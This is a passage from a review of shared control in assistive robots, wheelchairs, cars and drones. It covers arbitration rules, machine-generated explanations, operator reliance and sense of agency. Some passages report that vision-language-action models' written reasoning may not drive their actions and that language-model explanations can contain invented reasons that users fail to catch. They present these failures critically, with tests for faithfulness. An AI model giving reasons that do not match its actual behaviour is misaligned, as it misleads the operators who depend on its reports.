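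Trautman traces the flaw in linear blending to its assumption that the operator and the machine each have only one possible future. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), he had already argued that linear blending is a special case of a more general probabilistic method, and had proved that linear blending is suboptimal for agreement with the operator, safety and efficiency. The general method compares the probabilities of many combinations of possible futures for the operator, the machine and everything moving around them. The machine then carries out its part of the most probable combination.

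Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, turned this into a practical rule for a wheelchair. The software scores each velocity u_r that the path planner considers safe:

$$\text{score} = e^{-\lVert u_h - u_r\rVert^2/2\gamma}\; p(u_h)\; p(u_r)$$

The first factor measures agreement with the operator, and disagreement lowers it less when γ is larger. The second, p(u_h), accounts for an input device that conveys the operator's wishes imprecisely. The third, p(u_r), is the planner's rating, based on heading, clearance and speed. Ezeh and colleagues treat a joystick as exact, so only the first and third factors matter for the wheelchair at the pillar. The table uses invented ratings and γ = 0.1.

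| Route | Planner's rating | Agreement with operator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Right | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Straight on | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

The chair goes left because the operator steered left and that side is nearly as good as the right. If something narrowed the left gap until its rating fell to 0.10 and the right gap's rating rose to 0.90, the chair would go right, by a score of 0.15 to 0.10. The software could then report that the left gap was too tight. In both cases the chair follows a route that the planner had evaluated, so the reasons for that route are also reasons for the motion.

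A collision guard that ignores unsafe commands is the obvious fix for linear blending, but it can override an operator who has better information. Trautman gives the example of a robot in a crowded hallway. Its operator hears a lift arriving, knows that the crowd is about to clear, and directs the robot straight ahead. The guard detects only the people blocking the way and overrides the command. The robot edges toward the side of the hallway, where it gets caught between the lift and the people walking into it. A car with a similar guard might never merge into heavy traffic, even after its driver had spotted a gap. Trautman's method keeps unlikely but possible routes under consideration, so the operator's command can shift the choice to one of them.

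### How far the argument goes

Trautman is right that an interface can't supply a reason that never existed, but it can change what the operator does next, and operators may need it most when the arbitration rule is badly designed. If a screen shows early enough that the machine plans to pass to the right of the pillar, the operator may decide to go right too, and the conflict disappears. Even the message "the commands are cancelling out" is useful when the pillar is still two metres away.

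A better rule doesn't remove the need for explanations either. When an arm detours around a joint limit, it does so for a good reason that the operator can't see. People can also misunderstand actions they agree with. Trautman suggests that reducing disagreement might reduce mode confusion, in which a pilot doesn't understand what the autopilot is doing, because a pilot who agrees with the autopilot isn't confused. But players in Cimolino and colleagues' games often liked what their character did and were wrong about who had done it.

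Linear blending with a changing weight may also avoid the pillar. These two commands are 62 degrees apart, so Zhou and colleagues' agreement rule would give the machine a share of about 94 per cent, and the chair would pass on the right. But the rule doesn't always work. If each party steered 45 degrees away from the pillar, the commands would be at right angles, the machine's share would be exactly 50 per cent, and the chair would go straight on again.

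The probabilistic method depends on accurate probabilities. Trautman acknowledges that nobody knows the full joint distribution in advance, so his proofs apply to a model of it. He also promotes the method as needing little manual tuning, yet Ezeh and colleagues set γ and the planner's weights by trial and error. If the chair will not enter the left-hand gap because somebody chose a large γ, the clearance is only part of the true reason.

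Trautman's examples of the obstacle, the hallway and the merging car are thought experiments. Ezeh and colleagues ran an actual experiment in which people drove a simulated wheelchair along a tight corridor and through a doorway. They used a joystick, a head-array (switches around the head) or a sip-puff switch, which the user operates by breathing through a tube. Thirteen able-bodied people took part, and the analysis covers the ten who finished with the sip-puff switch. The linear version gave the machine more control as the chair came closer to obstacles.

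| Average collisions | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head-array | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

With these two devices, both methods significantly reduced collisions, but neither significantly improved driving with the joystick. With the sip-puff switch, the hardest device to use, participants had fewer collisions under the probabilistic method than under linear blending, but the linear results varied so widely (a standard deviation of 14) that the difference may be due to chance. With the head-array, participants generally preferred linear blending. Ezeh and colleagues think it may have been easier to learn because it restricted the chair's motion less. A companion paper, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), reports that the probabilistic method was safer, particularly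 for novices.

The simulator test only loosely matches Trautman's example. The planner's goal was always a point one metre away in the direction the user had indicated, so its preferred path probably seldom passed an obstacle on the opposite side from the user's. The questionnaires covered workload, usefulness and satisfaction, not whether people understood why the chair turned. The claim that the probabilistic rule makes an interface's job "vastly easier" is therefore plausible but untested.

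### Reasons that other rules supply

Most designers haven't adopted Trautman's method, and the rules they use instead differ a good deal in the reasons they make available.

| What sets the machine's share | Reason it can supply | How the reason can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the inferred goal | "You probably want the cup" | Leaves out the machine's own accuracy |
| Confidence in the goal and in its own accuracy | "Cup identified, exact position uncertain" | A single weight conceals which doubt applies |
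| Fuzzy if-then rules | "Oncoming car is close" | Several rules act at once |
| Number of sensible routes | "Two ways round, you choose" | A neural network makes the final decision |
| No separate weight (end-to-end learning) | None ready-made | A fluent reason may be invented |

A weight based on confidence in the goal, like the one Belsare and colleagues used, explains how much control the machine has, but not the direction of its command. Telling the operator that the machine is "80 per cent confident you want the cup" doesn't explain why the arm is approaching the cup from above. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice add that such confidence estimates are noisy, and that an operator who loses authority to a confident but mistaken machine ends up fighting it.

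Designers disagree about which way the weight should change during a reach. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, found that many give the machine more control near the target, because by then it's clearer which object the operator wants. Some argue for the reverse, because small errors in sensing and movement matter more close up. If an arm's position error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre along each axis, the arm misses its target by more than 2 centimetres about a quarter of the time. An error that size makes no difference half a metre from a cup, but it may determine whether the gripper closes on the handle.

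Li and colleagues' model includes both effects, so as the hand approaches the target, confidence in the goal rises and confidence in the machine's accuracy falls. They estimate the target from the operator's gaze and hand movements. If the gaze estimate has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres and the hand estimate has one of 3, the combined estimate has one of 2.4. In simulations and experiments, the model was more effective than existing policies and more "friendly", their measure of how well the robot cooperates.

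For an explanation, the two kinds of confidence are more useful than the weight they produce. Far from the table, a low weight may come from low confidence about which object the operator wants, and a clearer push would help. Close to the cup, the same weight may come from low confidence about exactly where the handle is. Pushing harder toward the cup won't fix that, so the operator should take over the fine positioning. The software calculates the two kinds of confidence separately, so it could easily report whichever is lower.

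Fuzzy logic comes closer to ordinary language because its rules consist of words. Marcano, Tango and colleagues (2022), in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?*, chose it partly for this reason. Their simulated car shares the steering with a driver who wants to overtake a slow lorry on a two-way road. The arbitration module takes three inputs:

- the car's position: right, border or left
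- the driver's intention: away from the lane, stay or return
- the risk from an oncoming car: far or close

The output is the machine's level of authority, from manual through assistance to override, which sets the maximum torque of its steering correction. The dashboard could display a rule such as "If the car is in the left lane and the oncoming car is close, override" without rewording.

The correspondence isn't perfect, because an oncoming car can be partly "close" and partly "far". Suppose it counts as 70 per cent close, which calls for 5 newton metres, and 30 per cent far, which calls for 1. A simple weighted average gives 3.8, so "Oncoming car is close" is the main reason for the torque but not the only one. The "driver's intention" is also just the car's sideways movement. If a distracted driver drifts over the line, the software treats that as an intention to leave the lane. A message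 saying the driver intends to leave would accurately report the software's input but be wrong about the driver.

Thirteen people each drove for about ten minutes with this system and about ten minutes with a conventional one. The conventional system switched off when the driver applied more than 3 newton metres of torque to the wheel, and it gave no further help during the overtaking manoeuvre. Shared control did better on safety, usability and acceptance. But the two systems differed in when they handed over control, whether they corrected the steering and what they displayed, so the result doesn't show whether the readable rules contributed anything.

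Toussaint and Mainprice take a different approach, which suits the pillar well. Their software computes a direction for every possible goal, represents each as a probability distribution around a circle, and adds the distributions. If the sum has one clear peak, the sensible routes point the same way and the robot should take more control. If it has several peaks, because the arm is in front of an obstacle or between two objects, the robot has reached a decision point and the operator should have more control. The robot could then explain briefly, "There are two ways round, so you choose."

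The peaks affect the weight only indirectly, by determining the reward for a neural network during training. The network loses reward for departing from the operator's command at a decision point, and for departing from the best command toward the operator's true goal elsewhere. It also gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for hitting the obstacle. "You have control because there are two routes" therefore describes what the designers trained the network to do, but the network may do something else at any given moment. Before giving this explanation, the software can partly check it by comparing the network's output with the operator's command. The system outperformed direct control in simulations that used simulated operators instead of people.

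End-to-end learned assistance leaves even less to report. When a network takes in the camera image and the operator's command and outputs one action, the software can measure the departure u − u_h but can't split it into a weight and a disagreement. *Assistron* combines the operator's commands with a pretrained vision-language-action model, which keeps the operator's contribution explicit, but the model's part still comes without a reason. Rerunning the network with changed inputs can recover some of the missing information. Using the same image with no joystick input shows how much the operator's push mattered. If the software blanks out the bowl and the action stays the same, the arm wasn't avoiding the bowl.

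### Giving up some help to be understood

A designer can also choose a less capable form of assistance because operators can understand it more easily. Nick Walker did this for a simulated robot arm in his University of Washington thesis, *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (2025). The conventional method of inferring the operator's goal from the arm's recent path works poorly in a pile of blocks, where many goals fit the same path. Operators who try to correct a wrong guess may move the arm oddly to signal what they want, without knowing how the software will interpret the movement.

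Walker's software uses only the direction in which the gripper is currently pointing. It extends a line from the gripper to the first surface it meets and places a provisional grasp there, at right angles to the surface. It then tests 7,125 slightly shifted and rotated versions within a disc 2 centimetres wide and 1 centimetre thick. The nearest one that doesn't collide with anything appears on the screen as a "ghost" gripper. The operator can ignore it, point somewhere else or hold down a button to send the arm there.

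A larger search region lets the software find better grasps near where the operator pointed, but the ghost may jump when the operator moves only slightly. A small region keeps the suggestion where the operator pointed, so "because you pointed there" is a nearly complete explanation of any suggestion. The exception is a feature that snaps the suggestion to common grasps, such as one aligned with the middle of a block.

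Twenty people, many of them roboticists, stacked blocks with the pointing method, with conventional inference and with no assistance. They failed significantly fewer grasps with pointing than with either alternative. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the system's suggestions at 4.7 for pointing and 3.4 for inference. They rated their understanding of the assistance at 4.6 for pointing and 4.3 for inference, which was not a significant difference. When asked which system's behaviour they understood best, 14 chose pointing and 5 chose inference, but that difference wasn't significant either.

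The experiment supports pointing more clearly as a method of control than as a way to improve understanding. It tested only one size of search region, so it didn't measure how much help people lose, or how much understanding they gain, as the region shrinks. The operator also accepts or rejects each suggestion instead of having it blended into their movement, which probably makes it easier to tell who did what.

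### Turning a policy into words

If the arbitration rule or the machine's policy is too complicated to display, software can try to describe it in words. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) presented an early system that lets robots summarise their own policies and answer questions about them. They demonstrated it on controllers built from conditional logic and on two kinds of reinforcement learning, one of which used neural networks. Later researchers class it with methods that fill in language templates, which restrict what a robot can say.

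Templates have an important advantage, though, because their messages match the controller's belief unless the program has a bug. Belsare and colleagues' spoken messages, for example, are fixed sentences into which the software inserts the object's name and the confidence score that the controller is using. A language model's wording can be more flexible, but it may have no connection to the controller.

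Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model while keeping that connection. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. The user steers it toward an object, and the robot offers actions that the two then complete under shared control. When it doesn't offer an expected action, the user can ask why. A language model picks out the object and the action in the question and searches the robot's own records in four steps:

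1. Is the object in the database of things the robot knows?
2. Is the action in fact available right now?
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene?
4. Is the action blocked because some condition is unmet?

If the user asks why the robot can't pour into the green mug, the fourth step may find that the robot's record doesn't show it holding a bottle. The user can also contradict an answer. If the robot says "The microwave is closed" and the user replies "But the microwave is open!", the software corrects the record and offers the action again. A faithful explanation can therefore be factually wrong. The microwave was open, but the robot had refused because its record listed it as closed, and the user needed to know that to fix the problem.

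Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 situations, three times each, using a digital copy of the robot. One of the researchers and a language model judged the answers against the correct ones, and their judgments agreed closely. The method correctly explained every case in which the robot hadn't located an object, and 79 per cent of the cases with an unmet condition. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for the kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. A short dictionary of such names raised the score to 92 per cent.

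The same model did considerably worse when it had the camera image but not the robot's records, which is good evidence that common sense and a view of the scene cannot replace access to the controller. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study. Their method explains why an action is unavailable, but not why the arm moves as it does once the user and the robot have started an action.

A system without access to the controller can still learn from its behaviour. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate a policy. To explain an action, they take the branch of the tree that leads to it and ask a language model to put that branch into words. They tested this mainly in a simulated rescue, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Because they had written the rescuers' policies,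 they could check the explanations against the true strategies and goals.

The test was most revealing when an action fitted two strategies, exploring first or clearing rubble first. When the engineer was exploring, a language model that saw only the situation or examples of past behaviour never identified the strategy. It assumed, reasonably but wrongly, that a rescuer would clear rubble. When it was also given the branch from the decision tree, it was right 90 per cent of the time. But it identified the engineer's exact goal in only 35 per cent of those cases, and the goal is often what matters most to an operator. The language model was GPT-4. A current one would probably write better explanations, but it would still have to guess when two strategies fit the same action.

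In a study with 29 people, participants predicted the engineer's next move more accurately with the tree-based explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. They could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some recognised that an explanation didn't match the engineer's strategy but liked it as much as, or more than, one that did. Operators therefore can't be relied on to catch a false reason, so reasons have to be checked before operators hear them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee that an explanation reflects the policy's actual reasoning, and argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful. Their decision trees also can't take camera images as input, so they can't be used for many robot arms.

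*AURA* (2026), a shared-control system for a robot that travels along city streets, uses a vision-language model to write reasons for the robot's behaviour from video. These reasons serve as training material for interpreting human instructions. Since they come from the video and not from the controller, nothing ensures that they are faithful. The model's instructions do include a sensible caveat that some actions have no reason "other than the human controller's intention". Without it, the model may well attribute a swerve to a nearby lamp post when the operator simply wanted to go left.

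Other systems produce language and actions together. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) aims only to convey what the robot is doing and how, which lets people infer the reason without being told. Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before each action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out that this reasoning may not explain the action, which could come from a parallel computation that doesn't use the text. To test this, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing "cup" to "bowl" in the written reasoning. If the arm still reaches for the cup, the text didn't control the action. The paper regards such interventions as generally impractical to train on directly and rewards the model for meeting a weaker condition.

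*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for language models that doesn't require access to their internals: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different situation. The test suits shared control well because the software can create that situation by replaying a single step, which is too short for the operator to react. Suppose a language model attributes an arm's swerve to a bowl, but the logged machine command, with a weight of 0.8, turned the arm back from the elbow's limit. If the software removes the bowl from the scene and recomputes the step, the arm still swerves. If it relaxes the elbow's limit instead, the arm goes straight, so the software can discard the explanation about the bowl.

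## What explanations do to reliance, attention and the sense of control

A true explanation can still leave the operator worse off. Suppose a robot arm swerves, and the screen correctly shows that a bowl is in the way. The operator relaxes and stops pushing, and the arm continues past the bowl to the wrong cup. The operator understood a faithful explanation, but it led them to accept help they should have resisted.

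### Right help and wrong help

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. Reliance is appropriate, in the definition they adopt, when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calls the same two errors "misuse" and "disuse". For shared control, they can be written as two rates:

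$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong help accepted}}{\text{all wrong help}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right help rejected}}{\text{all right help}}$$

Liu and colleagues exaggerated their robot arm's motion to address under-reliance. They point out that people keep steering after an arm has correctly inferred their goal, because they can't tell that it has.

Over-reliance may come more easily in shared control than with advice, because an operator can often accept the machine's help by doing nothing, whereas ignoring advice means rejecting it. With Zhou and colleagues' robotic arm, for instance, letting go of the joystick gives the machine full control.

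An invented example shows why both rates matter. An operator makes 100 reaches with an arm that infers the right object 80 times. Each time the operator rejects correct help, they finish the reach by hand and lose 5 seconds. Each time they accept wrong help, they put the object back, start again and lose 20 seconds.

| | No display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Right help accepted (out of 80) | 60 | 68 |
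| Wrong help accepted (out of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Overall acceptance | 66% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 15% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 60% |
| Time lost | 220 s | 300 s |

The operator makes slightly more correct decisions with the display (76, against 74 without it) but loses more time, because accepting wrong help loses four times as much time as rejecting right help. The display would therefore look effective in an experiment that measured only acceptance or only correct decisions.

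The result also depends on the software's accuracy. With the same rates and time losses, the display would save time if the software inferred the right object in more than about 92 per cent of cases. If the software is never wrong in an experiment, a display that makes people more likely to accept its inferences can only appear beneficial.

### Which experiments included wrong help

Few shared-control experiments have combined explanations with deliberately wrong help. The closest is an online game by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*. Players defend cities by shooting down missiles while a software agent moves the crosshair. They can take over the aiming at any time, and their commands override the agent's. The researchers made 20 per cent of the agent's decisions wrong, so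 it aimed at harmless missiles or ignored dangerous ones.

The 180 players formed six groups, each with a different display. One display marked the missiles that the agent considered threats, another drew each missile's path, and a third showed the order in which the agent planned to aim at its targets. Players who saw the agent's plan left the aiming to it significantly more than players with three of the other displays. (The paper's discussion says that displays of this kind lowered reliance, but the comparisons it reports show the opposite.)

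It is unclear whether the extra reliance was a good thing, because Daronnat and colleagues recorded how long players controlled the crosshair in total, not whether they took over when the agent was wrong. When players did all the aiming themselves, those who saw the agent's plan hit a smaller share of the dangerous missiles than they had without any display. The display that encouraged the most reliance may therefore have distracted people from the task.

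*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses data from an experiment with a better measure of behaviour. In 7,435 episodes, 120 people watched a robot move and could step in at any time by applying force. They could think the robot was learning from them, but it followed paths planned in advance. The researchers made some of its goals slightly off target or the wrong colour, and varied how legible its motion was. They recorded how far the robot had got when each person first corrected it. An early correction to a wrong movement is good evidence that someone has noticed the error, whatever they say about trust. The robot moved by itself until the person stepped in, so the arrangement was closer to traded control than to shared control.

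In one test of their earlier system, Belsare and colleagues asked people to pick up an object placed between the only two objects that a conventional form of assistance included as possible goals. The software therefore always assigned high confidence to a wrong goal. People performed significantly better without its help, and one participant thought the task was impossible with it. The experiment didn't test whether seeing the software's short list of objects would have helped, because it compared methods of assistance rather than displays.

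In the best-known experiments on displays, the software made no planned errors. Brooks and Szafir measured how much people kept their hands off the joystick, but not whether they were right to do so. In the later study of pictures and speech by Belsare and colleagues, the software did make mistakes, but the results don't separate people's responses to its right and wrong guesses. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid measured how closely pilots' commands matched the safe ones, which measures acceptance when the software is always right.

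### Reasons and confidence scores

Experiments on advice have measured separately how often people reject correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, and the results are mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the explanations helped people catch errors. The explanations helped overall only because the advice was correct often enough.

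Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship, with an imperfect adviser to help them avoid collisions. In one experiment with 56 students, half also saw a score showing the adviser's confidence. Those who saw the score followed 76.2 per cent of the right advice, compared with 74.5 per cent for the others, and 60.6 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51.3 per cent. Neither difference was significant.

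The confidence score may have failed because its range was narrow. It was between 75 and 80 per cent on the easiest problems, where the advice was always right, and between 65 and 69 per cent on the hardest, where the advice was wrong about four times in ten. A student who saw the score drop from 78 to 67 had little reason to suspect that the adviser had become much less reliable.

Giving operators an AI's reasons seems to work better than showing them confidence scores. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed unmanned vehicles with an automated adviser. When the display was more transparent, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Information about the adviser's confidence did not improve their accuracy. Raees and Papangelis likewise list showing an AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate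 reliance, but they also list explanations by example and explanations that identify influential features. The methods that did help include "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they accept the AI's answer.

A shared arm could make its operator think once per reach, by prompting them to confirm the object before assistance begins, but it can't stop to do this before every command. Confirmation would add a step even when the arm had identified the right object, so it makes most sense where a mistake would have serious consequences.

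Explaining the adviser in advance may also help. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the adviser took the rules of navigation into account. These students followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier study with a different version of the adviser. It is less clear whether they also followed more of the correct advice. The reported improvement is in following advice to turn left, which goes against the usual rule. Students followed this advice 61 per cent of the time, but the paper gives the earlier study's rate as 48 per cent in one place and 63 per cent in another, and the higher figure would mean there was no improvement. The adviser's method had also changed between the studies, so the instructions may not have caused either difference.

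Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for any of these measures. In the first of Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between trust and following the advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it. People said they relied on the AI more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they made more use of the underlying evidence. The explanations may have persuaded people and the evidence may have made them cautious, but it is equally possible that people who already doubted the AI looked for evidence.

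### Awareness, workload and performance

An explanation also takes up attention, and the operator of a shared machine has little to spare. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on this problem, published up to January 2021, in fields where mistakes can be dangerous. More than half were military. The effects of greater transparency varied with the task.

| What people did | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
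|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected the machine's proposals | 6 | One study, mixed results | No change | Usually better at telling right proposals from wrong |
| Supervised the machine and stepped in | 5 | Same or better | Usually the same or lower | Usually better |
| Only watched | 6 | Mostly no change | Mixed | Hardly any data |

Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one of those two, people's eyes rested on the display for longer when it showed more information, which may only mean that they were reading it.

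Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators show how much the design of an explanation matters. Operators' awareness improved when the plant's automation announced which equipment had failed and why, but not when it announced only which equipment had failed. In the third experiment, a single automated agent ran the whole plant, and operators who had separate screens showing its activities noticed fewer problems than those who did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention that the operators needed for the plant itself.

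The same could happen with a robot arm if the operator has to look away from the gripper to read why it is turning.

Later reviews support the general finding. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also made people depend on the automation more. The results were less encouraging in the 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, which looked at whether people relied on the right advice. Seven of the studies reported an improvement, five reported a decline and six found no clear effect.

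None of this evidence is about operators who steer at the same time as the machine. People in these experiments could usually read a display before they acted, and any movement that followed was clearly theirs or the machine's. In shared control, reading takes time away from steering, and the operator's commands affect the outcome throughout. The finding that transparency adds no workload is the least likely to hold in shared control.

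The evidence is also limited because twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the field, and some had as few as ten participants. The review left out experiments that measured only trust or usability, so it doesn't show whether people's feelings about a system matched their use of it.

### Drones that report people who aren't there

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied how people respond when a machine gives a wrong reason for its behaviour. Their study concerns supervision, not shared control. Participants watched recordings, each about a minute and a half long, of four drones searching an area autonomously. When a drone changed its behaviour, the screen showed an explanation, for example that the drone was flying lower and slower because of mist.

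In some recordings the explanation was false. One drone reported a person on the ground and began to follow them, but no one was there. Of the crowd workers who watched this, 87.5 per cent understood what the drone was doing. But on average they answered only 23 per cent of the questions about the state of the mission correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for workers who watched a drone respond to real mist. Five of the seven drone experts also believed the person was real.

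These people knew what the drone was doing and why, but they didn't know it was mistaken. They would have scored well on a test of understanding that covered only the drone's action and the reason for it.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine tells you despite evidence against it. The experiment can't show this because it had no recordings without an explanation to compare with. People might have believed the drone just as readily if it had silently begun to follow something.

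One detail does suggest how an explanation could make errors harder to catch. The more detailed version included still pictures from the drone's camera so that people could check its claim without looking elsewhere on the screen. A few participants looked at these pictures instead of the live video. This is convenient, but if the drone is wrong, they are checking its conclusion against pictures that the same system chose.

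The study also suggests that detailed explanations can overload people. When two events happened at once, 64 per cent of the crowd workers given a brief explanation understood both, compared with 48 per cent of those given a detailed one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because only 78 crowd workers took part and each watched one of five recordings. If the groups were about the same size, the difference comes to two or three people. The workers' comments are more convincing, since their most common complaint, which the researchers counted 22 times, was that things happened too fast.

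For teams of drones, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend brief explanations, with more detail when a drone's decision is uncertain or could endanger the mission. An operator who shares control of one robotic arm has fewer machines to follow but also has to steer, so brevity is probably at least as important there.

### Letting people set the machine's share

Explanations may also affect the operator's sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how this feeling changes with the machine's share of control, and then let people choose that share. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward objects on a table. The software always had the correct target and steered straight toward it.

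The arm's direction was a blend of the two commands, but its speed followed the joystick, so it did not move unless the person pushed. Even at α = 1, when the machine fully controlled the direction, the person could still stop or slow the arm.

In the first part of the study, the researchers set α and hid it from participants, who did pairs of reaches and said which had more assistance. Most could tell the difference when the two values of α were at least 0.2 apart, but not when they were only 0.1 apart. People might therefore not notice a weight that rises by 0.1 at a time, although the experiment didn't test gradual changes.

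After each pair, participants rated statements about the second reach, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Their sense of agency fell as α rose. It was highest when the arm took longer paths, which had the least help. Some reaches with a high α combined a nearly direct path with an agency rating above neutral, so the two don't always conflict.

In the second part, participants set α themselves with a dial they could turn at any time. A screen showed the current value as a bar and a percentage. In about 54 per cent of the 192 reaches, the average α was at or close to 0.5. It was around 1 for 20 per cent of reaches and 0 for 5 per cent.

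The dial started at 0.5 every time, so the results don't establish that people want an even split. Participants didn't move it during two thirds of the reaches. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people and that the dial may have been too much trouble to use while steering. They had also told participants that speed didn't matter, which removed one of the main reasons to want more help. The clearest result is that no single setting would have suited everyone, since one in five reaches had almost full assistance and a few had none.

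### Measuring the gap between command and motion

A robot can't ask its user to fill in a questionnaire in the middle of a reach. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a measure that the software can calculate continuously, the angle between the operator's command u_h and the command that the arm carries out, u:

$$\theta_d = \text{arctan2}\big(\lvert u \times u_h\rvert,\; u \cdot u_h\big)$$

In the earlier example of a push to the right and a machine command forward, the angle is 18 degrees at α = 0.25 and 45 degrees at α = 0.5. In the experiment, reaches with larger average angles tended to have lower agency ratings.

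The measure is based on a theory that people feel agency when an action's result matches what they expected. If a large angle lasted for a second or two, the software could reduce its share of control or offer an explanation at that point.

The link between the angle and the sense of agency needs more testing before anyone relies on it. A higher α tends to increase the angle and reduce the sense of agency, so the two could be correlated even if people didn't notice the angle. To rule this out, an experiment would have to keep α constant and vary how far the machine's command differs from the operator's.

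The angle would also miss some conflicts on arms that blend speed as well as direction. If the operator commands 0.2 metres per second forward, the machine commands 0.2 backward and α is 0.4, the arm moves forward at 0.04. The angle is zero, as it would be in perfect agreement, although the arm moves at only a fifth of the speed the operator commanded. The size of the departure, u − u_h, would show the lost speed, but neither measure distinguishes a welcome correction from an unwelcome one.

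### Help that feels like one's own action

People who want to feel in control could lose that feeling if an explanation shows them that they were not. A user who steers a spoon neatly into a bowl may be pleased with the result. If the screen then shows that the software corrected the path by 20 degrees, the user learns that they were only partly responsible for the neat movement.

The case for not reporting corrections is strongest for people who use an assistive device every day. Collier and colleagues warn that people may abandon a device that gives them little sense of agency. Someone who relies on an assistive arm for every meal may not want it to report each correction, even if every report is true.

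On the other hand, people who take credit for the machine's work have less control than they think, and may misjudge what they can do without it. They may attempt something difficult when the assistance is off, or blame themselves when the software makes a mistake, as one of the *Rocket League* players did.

The conflict between explaining assistance and preserving the user's satisfaction may be smaller than it seems. In a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura, cited by Collier and colleagues, people credited themselves with an improvement that assistance had produced, even though they knew about it. If the same is true of robot arms, a designer can explain the help beforehand without taking away the user's satisfaction. A notice after every correction might have a different effect.

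An explanation might increase the sense of agency. If that sense depends on whether the motion matches expectations, an operator who knows that the arm is about to go around a bowl should find the detour less jarring. But Collier and colleagues propose that people expect the arm to follow their command whatever the value of α, which suggests that an explanation might not help. Their experiment can't resolve this because they asked about agency only in the part where α was hidden, not in the part where it was on the screen.

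Until someone tests this directly, a reasonable compromise is to explain routine corrections in advance and save live messages for cases where the machine may be pursuing a different goal from the operator's. The operator needs to know about those cases because a feeling of control is misleading in them.

### What a sound test needs

A convincing experiment on explanations in shared control would need a group that gets no explanation, which the drone study lacked. It would also need enough wrong guesses by the AI to measure over-reliance. Pharmer and colleagues gave each student eight pieces of wrong advice. The group with confidence scores followed 9 percentage points more of it, but given the reported standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from -8 to +26 points, so the experiment couldn't rule out a serious increase in over-reliance.

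The wrong guesses should be realistic. An arm that sets off toward two neighbouring objects and gradually turns toward the wrong one is a better test than one that heads in an obviously wrong direction from the start, which anyone will stop. In the first case, the operator has to notice the error in time to correct it.

The participants should include the people who will use the machine. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were not experts in the task. Belsare and colleagues recruited theirs on a university campus and say future work should prioritise people with motor impairments. Collier and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. A user who finds it hard to push firmly against the arm may also appear to accept wrong help that they have recognised but can't stop.

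Experiments should mainly measure the operator's behaviour, separately for right and wrong help. Useful measures include how soon the operator first pushes against a wrong movement, how often they interrupt a right one, and the final outcome. Agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance, because the operator may already have been steering toward the cup when the machine did the same. Most experiments on advice deal with this by having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Shared control has no such moment, so the experimenter has to assign the operator's goal or ask about it in advance.

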